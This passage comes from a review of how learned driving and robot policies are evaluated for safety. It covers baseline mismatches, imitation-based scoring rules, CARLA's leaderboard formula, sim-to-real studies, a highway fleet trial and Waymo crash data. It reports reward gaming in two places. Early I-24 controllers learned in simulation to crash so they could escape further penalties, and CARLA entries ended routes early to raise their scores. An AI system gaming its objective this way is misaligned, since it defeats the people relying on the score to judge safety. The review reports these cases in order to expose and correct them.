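Dividing by distance makes the full method look safest, but dividing by progress puts it level with the two simpler versions. This is because its car drove slightly farther but did not get as close to the goal. The barriers are concentrated near the goals, so a car that stays away from the goals also has less to hit. Since no car completed any part of the task, none of these columns can show which method drives more safely.

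The averages leave out one policy, an untrained starting network that was all its training run had saved. Tetteh and Fleming at first tested it along with the others. Including it would have raised the bonus-only method's average cost from 22 to 117.

### The baseline that reversed the result

A new method's apparent benefit also depends on how well the researchers set up its competitor. Tetteh and Fleming had two versions of PPO-Lagrangian for the race track, neither of which used CLIP. The matched version made 40 passes over each batch of experience, as the new method did, while the unmatched version made 10. The two versions also differed in training seeds and in the starting value of λ.

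| Method | Training seeds | Catastrophic episodes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, matched | 2 | 2.5% | 11 |
| With CLIP | 5 | 8.0% | 22 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, unmatched | 3 | 18.3% | 109 |

The new method looks much safer than the unmatched version but less safe than the matched one. The matched version has only two seeds, and nobody measured how far its cars drove, so its cost may also be low because the cars hardly moved. Tetteh and Fleming therefore draw no conclusions about safety from the comparison.

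The June paper's table of settings lists 40 passes for every method. The September paper lists 10 for the unmatched version, although both report the same training cost for it, 55.8. Readers of the June paper could not have known that the baseline had different settings.

### Rules that reward copying the recording

A scoring rule can favour one kind of planner. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tests a planner that calculates a new three-second path ten times a second, prioritising safety over traffic law, comfort and speed. The paper runs the planner among scripted IDM cars in 150 scenes recorded by Waymo and scores it on 25 rules. For comparison, it also scores a replay of the human driver's recorded path.

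Two of the rules measure the distance from that recorded path. One requires the car to stay within 2.4 metres of the human's position at each moment, and the other requires it to stay within 4 metres and face roughly the same way. The replay scores 100% on both by definition, however well the human drove. A planner that chooses the next lane, or sets off two seconds later, loses points even if it drives perfectly.

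The planner scored 10.1 percentage points below the replay on these two rules, with a 95% interval of 6.6 to 14.0. On the 16 safety and traffic rules that do not refer to the recording, the average difference was −0.04 points, with an interval from −1.07 to +0.52. On the other seven rules, which cover matters such as comfort, the planner scored 0.75 points below the replay.

The two path rules also changed whether the planner or the replay did better in more scenes. With all 25 rules counted equally, the planner did worse than the replay in 44 scenes and better in 32, excluding differences of less than half a point. With only the 16 independent rules, it did worse in 30 and better in 34.

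Hajieghrary and colleagues also scored their own version of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed and a planner that steered along the route while the IDM controlled its speed.

| Planner | 16 independent rules | 2 path rules |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed human | 93.7% | 100% |
| New planner | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| PDM-Closed version | 91.5% | 67.9% |
| Simple IDM planner | 91.8% | 33.0% |

The last two planners are practically equal on the independent rules. If the path rules are included and all 18 rules count equally, PDM-Closed leads 88.9% to 85.3%, entirely because it stayed closer to the recorded human.

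The average difference of −0.04 points between the new planner and the human combines larger losses and gains on individual rules. The planner was 2.9 points worse at avoiding surfaces that cars cannot drive on, 2.3 worse on speed limits and 2.1 worse at staying on the drivable surface. Gains such as 2.6 points on following distance offset these losses. Averaging treats the rules as interchangeable, but leaving the road is usually more serious than following too closely. The losses were concentrated in the half of the scenes where the planner departed most from the recording.

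A replay is also a weaker standard than a human driver because it cannot react to the IDM cars. The replay scored 98.0% on avoiding vehicle collisions and the planner scored 98.5%, so the planner did about as well as a driver who could not see the simulated traffic.

nuPlan's progress term depends on the recording in a similar way. Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest that rules of this kind partly explain why planners' scores shift when learned traffic replaces IDM cars. The more the traffic reacts, the harder the recorded path is to follow. They recommend reporting the path rules separately as a measure of imitation. A rule against leaving the assigned route is still useful, but it can refer to the route on the map.

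### When stopping early raised the score

The scoring formula on the public leaderboard for the driving simulator CARLA rewarded planners for stopping before the end of a route. The driving score was the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* sets these factors at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign.

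Each factor applies to the whole score, including points for road already covered safely. After some distance, another collision would therefore lose more points than another kilometre would gain. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed mathematically that this scoring encourages competitors to end their routes early.

Suppose a planner hits one vehicle every 2 km on a 12 km route. The table shows its score if it stops just before the next collision. The last column uses a formula that the leaderboard adopted later, with an assumed coefficient of 0.7 for hitting a vehicle.

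| Distance | Collisions so far | Score, multiplied penalties | Score, later formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 4 km | 1 | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| 6 km | 2 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| 8 km | 3 | 14.4 | 21.5 |
| 10 km | 4 | 10.8 | 21.9 |
| 12 km | 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |

With multiplied penalties, the planner scores highest if it stops after 4 km. If infractions multiply the score by an average factor *q* for each kilometre, the score after *x* km is proportional to *x*·*q*^*x*, which peaks at *x* = −1/ln(*q*). Here *q* is the square root of 0.6, so the score peaks at about 3.9 km, regardless of the route's length.

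The CARLA team announced that competitors had learned to end the simulation after a certain percentage of the route, because driving further could lower their score. In Zimmerlin and colleagues' table of results from the leaderboard's secret test routes, the top entry scored 6.9 out of 100 and completed only 18% of the distance. The table does not show which entries stopped on purpose and which failed to finish for other reasons, such as getting stuck.

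The formula also distorts comparisons between planners that never stop deliberately. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the score can fall as a planner completes more of the route, even if its rate of infractions stays the same. For its longest routes, the paper therefore uses a normalized score, proposed by Zimmerlin and colleagues, that does not have this problem.

Long routes make the effect severe. The official routes contain around 100 difficult situations each, so a planner that lost 2% of its score in each situation would finish with 0.98^100, or 13%. Zimmerlin and colleagues' own planner scored 5.6 on the secret routes but 84 on Bench2Drive, whose routes are about 150 metres long with one difficult situation each. The towns also differed, and the planner may have been trained on Bench2Drive's towns, so route length doesn't explain the whole gap.

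In March 2025, the leaderboard switched to a new penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives it as:

penalty factor = 1 / (1 + sum of coefficient × number of infractions)

Each further infraction now takes away a smaller share of the score. At a steady rate of collisions, driving farther always raises the score, as the last column of the table shows, but only slightly. The planner in the example gains just 2.6 points over the final 8 km, and it could still score higher by stopping before an unusually dangerous stretch. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) adds that a collision often blocks the route or causes a timeout, which also lowers the completion part of the score.

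The change raised scores overall, so the CARLA team advises against comparing results from before and after it. If a planner's score rose between 2024 and 2026, the new formula may be the only reason.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Most of these problems are fairly easy to fix. To keep test maps separate in MetaDrive, a researcher could create a pool of 10,000 maps, train only on maps 0 to 8,999 and test on the rest. Seeds 9,000 to 9,999 are smaller than the pool size, so each one returns the map with its own number. The test program should also record the number of every map it loads, which would have exposed the June error at once.

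All methods should start each test episode with the same traffic, in a new simulator. A single traffic arrangement might favor one method, so it is better to prepare several for each map and test every method on all of them.

A baseline needs the same training settings, training seeds and amount of tuning as the new method. For the CLIP experiments, another useful baseline would be an agent that gets a constant bonus of about 0.06 per step. If it did as well as the CLIP agent on MetaDrive Hard, the improvement could not be due to what CLIP detected in the pictures.

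The number of seeds should depend on how much the trained policies vary. On MetaDrive Hard, the standard deviation of the catastrophe rate between seeds was 12.2 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 8.9 for the new method. With *n* seeds per method, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly:

1.96 × √((12.2² + 8.9²) / *n*)

This gives a margin of about 17 points with three seeds, 13 with five and 9 with ten. A margin of 5 points would take about 35 seeds per method, or 70 runs to compare two methods. At the training times that Tetteh and Fleming report, those runs would need about 370 hours on a graphics processor, less than a tenth of the 4,222 hours that their whole study used. By training fewer variants, they could have freed enough time to answer one question precisely.

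Papers should report progress in the same table as safety cost, using a measure that bonuses and collision penalties can't change, such as the share of the route completed. They should also report the number of episodes in which the agent barely moved, because average progress can hide these episodes.

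## Tests on real robots and real roads

The policy that performs best in simulation may do worse on a real machine, even when careful controls make the simulated comparison fair. Researchers can check this by running the same policies in both settings.

### Nine policies in a simulator and a real room

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation policies trained by reinforcement learning in the Habitat simulator. They put cardboard obstacles in a room, scanned it to make a virtual copy, and ran each policy 45 times in the real room and 45 times in the copy. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

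With the simulator set up much as it had been for a 2019 competition, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. A second measure, which also rewards short routes, had a correlation of 0.60, but 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in a different order in reality than in simulation.

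Much of the problem came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, and the simulator could then count this as a straight path through the wall. The real robot's bumper made it stop. With sliding switched off, the correlations rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the route measure, and only five pairs changed order.

Nine policies give only a rough estimate of a correlation. The 95% interval is about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first success correlation and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. Kadian and colleagues also used the same nine policies and the same room to pick the best of 22 simulator settings, so the improved correlations are probably somewhat too high.

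Sliding resembles the instant braking of IDM cars, since both let a policy succeed with movements that would fail elsewhere. The experiment gives good evidence that allowing such movements in a simulator can distort test scores, but little evidence of how this affects training. On the route measure, the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61 in the real room, and the six trained without it averaged 0.55. The two groups also trained with different amounts of random error in their movements, so the difference may not be due to sliding.

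It also provides little evidence about safety, because the room had no other moving agents and Kadian and colleagues compared success and route length, not collision counts. They allowed up to 40 collisions before stopping an episode to protect the robot, so the robot could hit several boxes and still succeed.

### The missing comparison of collision rates

Later studies have mostly compared success rates too. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between scores on an existing simulated benchmark and results on real robot hands and arms, so policies that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the real robots. In simulations designed to match the real set-up, the correlation was 0.895.

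*Sim2Val* (2025) comes closer to measuring safety on roads. It takes events from real test drives, such as stops and intersections, replays two seconds of each, and lets the driving policy continue in simulation for eight more seconds. Measures such as lane position and distance to the nearest road user agreed well with those from the real car. However, a car that keeps the right distance in ordinary driving may still crash in an unusual situation.

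Literature searches have turned up no study that correlates simulator scores with the collision rates of physical machines. One reason may be that researchers work hard to prevent physical collisions. For example, *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation* (2021) used simulation data recorded at about 30 km/h but ran its full-size test car at about 15 km/h for safety. At half the speed, a car needs about a quarter of the braking distance, so collision rates from such tests would not be comparable with those from the simulator.

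If researchers did collect these rates, they could use a measure used in *SimFoundry* (2026) to see how much the simulator's ranking errors matter. For each policy, the measure takes the largest real-world difference between that policy and any policy the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over all policies. Ranking two hospital robots in the wrong order would therefore raise the result much more if they had 1 and 4 collisions per hour than if they had 1.0 and 1.1.

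### Two robots on a factory floor

In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026) trained two robots to collect finished parts from two machines and take them to a drop-off area. There were no scripted robots or people. Their new method, FMAPPO, is a multi-agent version of PPO that processes lidar readings separately from task information. The table compares FMAPPO with two earlier methods in 15-second simulated episodes, with results averaged over seven training seeds.

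| Training method | Collisions | Parts delivered | Collisions per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 2.06 | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| SMAPPO | 1.99 | 2.77 | 0.72 |
| FMAPPO | 1.69 | 3.34 | 0.51 |

The new method reduced collisions per episode by 15% to 18%. It also delivered more parts, so collisions per delivery fell by 30% to 60%.

The average of 1.69 collisions in 15 seconds includes many events that involved no contact. The simulator draws a circle around each object, with a radius of 50 centimetres for a robot and 44 for a machine, and counts a collision whenever a robot's circle overlaps another circle or the edge of the arena. If two robots' centres come within a metre of each other, that counts as two collisions, one for each robot. The averages come from the last 200 episodes of training, when the robots' movements still included random variation, which probably raised the count.

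The reward may have encouraged some of these overlaps. A robot earned 15 points for collecting a part and 30 for delivering it. It lost 25 points for starting a collision and 1 more for each step the overlap lasted, so a trip with one brief collision still earned points overall.

Abdalwhab and colleagues then put the trained policy on two physical robots in a 6-by-6-metre arena. The robots used their own sensors and computers, but their arms were switched off, and a laptop simulated the machines' production. A robot "collected" a part by driving up to a box that stood in for a machine. Seven one-minute runs covered two floor layouts and different rates of sending new commands to the wheels. The robots completed their trips with one minor contact, when one touched the side of a box.

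This shows that the policy can work on real robots without further training, but seven minutes of testing is too short to establish a low collision rate. The six runs at 20, 40 and 60 commands per second had no contact. If contacts happen at random, six minutes without contact is still consistent with a rate of one every two minutes.

The physical runs also exposed a problem that had not appeared in simulation. The policy had trained with 20 commands per second. In simulated copies of the two layouts, with added sensor noise, 120 commands per second gave the best results overall and no collisions. On the real robots, 120 per second reduced the number of completed tasks, and the one contact occurred at that rate. The real lidar produced only about 34 readings per second, so the policy issued three or four commands for each new reading. Abdalwhab and colleagues had given the simulated lidar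 the same limit, and suggest that real communication and control delays explain the rest of the difference.

### A hundred cars near Nashville

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger test of learned controllers among ordinary drivers. In November 2022, 100 Nissan Rogues drove on Interstate 24 near Nashville during the morning rush. The aim was to save fuel by smoothing out stop-and-go waves, which form when one driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and the slowdown grows as it travels back through the traffic.

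The controllers learned in a one-lane simulator. The lead car replayed the recorded speeds of a real driver on the same highway, and behind it came the learning car, then 24 IDM cars. Jang and colleagues chose IDM settings that made small slowdowns grow into waves, which the controller needed for training.

Cars running early versions of the controller crashed in simulation. The first reward consisted only of penalties for fuel use and acceleration, so the cars learned to crash to avoid further penalties. The second version added a point for every step and a penalty for unsuitable gaps, but the cars still crashed. The crashes stopped with the third version, which looked further ahead and also counted the fuel used by all the cars behind.

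On the highway, the learned controller chose only the speed and following-gap settings of the car's factory-fitted adaptive cruise control, which then kept its distance from the car ahead. Other software limited the requested speed to between 20 and 73 mph, and to at most 5 mph above the car's recent average. The neural network received a signal when there was a car within about 80 metres ahead, but not the distance to it. Avoiding collisions therefore depended on the cruise control and the human driver.

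This arrangement was sensible for a public road, but it makes the experiment a weak test of learned safety. The controller could not cut in on other drivers, so it could not exploit their willingness to brake. The published results also cover speed and fuel use, not collisions.

Jang and colleagues measured the effect on traffic with 276 roadside cameras along 4.2 miles of the highway. Over the three days when most of the fleet used the learned controller, vehicles close behind a controlled car had less variable speeds and burned fuel more slowly than vehicles farther back. In slower traffic on the Friday, their measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations was 10.2 within 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.4 at 300 to 600 metres.

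These differences are consistent with smoother traffic, but nobody knows how the same traffic would have moved without the controlled cars. Jang and colleagues considered comparisons between days unreliable because traffic varied too much, and bad weather affected the one day without the main fleet. Vehicles close behind a controlled car were also slower on average, and slower cars tend to burn less fuel per second, so the fuel result does not show that these vehicles burned less per mile.

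The effect of the learned controller is also hard to separate from that of the central server, which used traffic data to suggest target speeds. The server was offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday, but the main analysis combines data from both days with Friday's.

### Waymo's injury crashes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has enough traffic data to measure crashes directly. In September 2026, the company said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The comparison covers 271 million driverless miles and assumes that the humans drove the same distance (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026).

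If 841 fewer injury crashes is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 (3.8 per million miles) and Waymo's cars had about 185 (0.7 per million miles). The estimate depends on how well Waymo matched the human drivers to its own roads and conditions, and Loupia cautions that the method affects the results.

The size of the advantage also depends on which crashes are counted. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). An independent study covering roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). These percentages do not contradict each other because they cover different sets of crashes.

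Waymo's injury count includes crashes in which another driver hits the Waymo car, whereas the nuPlan benchmark leaves most rear-end collisions out of its score. A Waymo car that blocked a road without injuring anyone would not affect the injury rate, but a benchmark would normally deduct points for lack of progress.

Benchmarks also cover far less driving than road tests. The 1,090 scenes in nuPlan's Val14 test set last 15 seconds each, which adds up to about four and a half hours, or 136 miles at an average of 30 mph. At Waymo's rate of about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, 136 miles in ordinary traffic would have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of including one. Benchmarks therefore have to select or create dangerous scenes.

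A large fleet encounters rare events without anyone having to invent them. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At the same injury rate, it would have about 34 injury crashes a quarter, enough for a doubling of the rate to be noticeable within a few months.

A low crash rate does not validate the simulated traffic in any particular benchmark, because the rate depends on the whole car and how the company operates it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), for instance, begins by arguing that cameras need to be combined with other kinds of sensor. Better sensors could prevent a crash regardless of the traffic used to train the driving software.

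### Separating the effect of simulated traffic

Drivers on real roads can behave in ways that scripted agents do not, such as reacting late, misjudging a gap or refusing to give way. To find out whether training with scripted agents leaves a policy unprepared for these drivers, researchers would need to test at least two policies that differ only in their training environment. The factory and highway tests each ran policies from only one training set-up on the physical machines, so they did not make this comparison.

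*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes an earlier experiment on a scaled-down physical testbed. Researchers compared two driving policies, one trained with random errors in its observations and actions and one trained without them. The policy trained with errors reduced travel time at a roundabout by 5%. A later experiment found that training against deliberate interference worked better still. These tests did isolate the effect of noise in training, but not the effect of how surrounding vehicles behave, and the reported gain was in speed rather than safety.

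The hospital could run the corresponding test in its basement. It would train one delivery policy among robots that always stop at one metre and another among robots with varied reactions, then alternate the two policies on the same physical robot. A person would need to supervise, and both policies would need the same speed limit and emergency stop.

Such a test would take a long time if it counted only collisions. If one policy had a minor collision every 10 hours and the other every 20, the hospital would need about 460 hours with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Close passes would probably be more common. If they were ten times as frequent as collisions and differed between the policies by the same factor, about 46 hours with each would be enough. The hospital would still have to check that the policy with fewer close passes also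 had fewer collisions, because a skilful robot can pass close to people often without hitting them.
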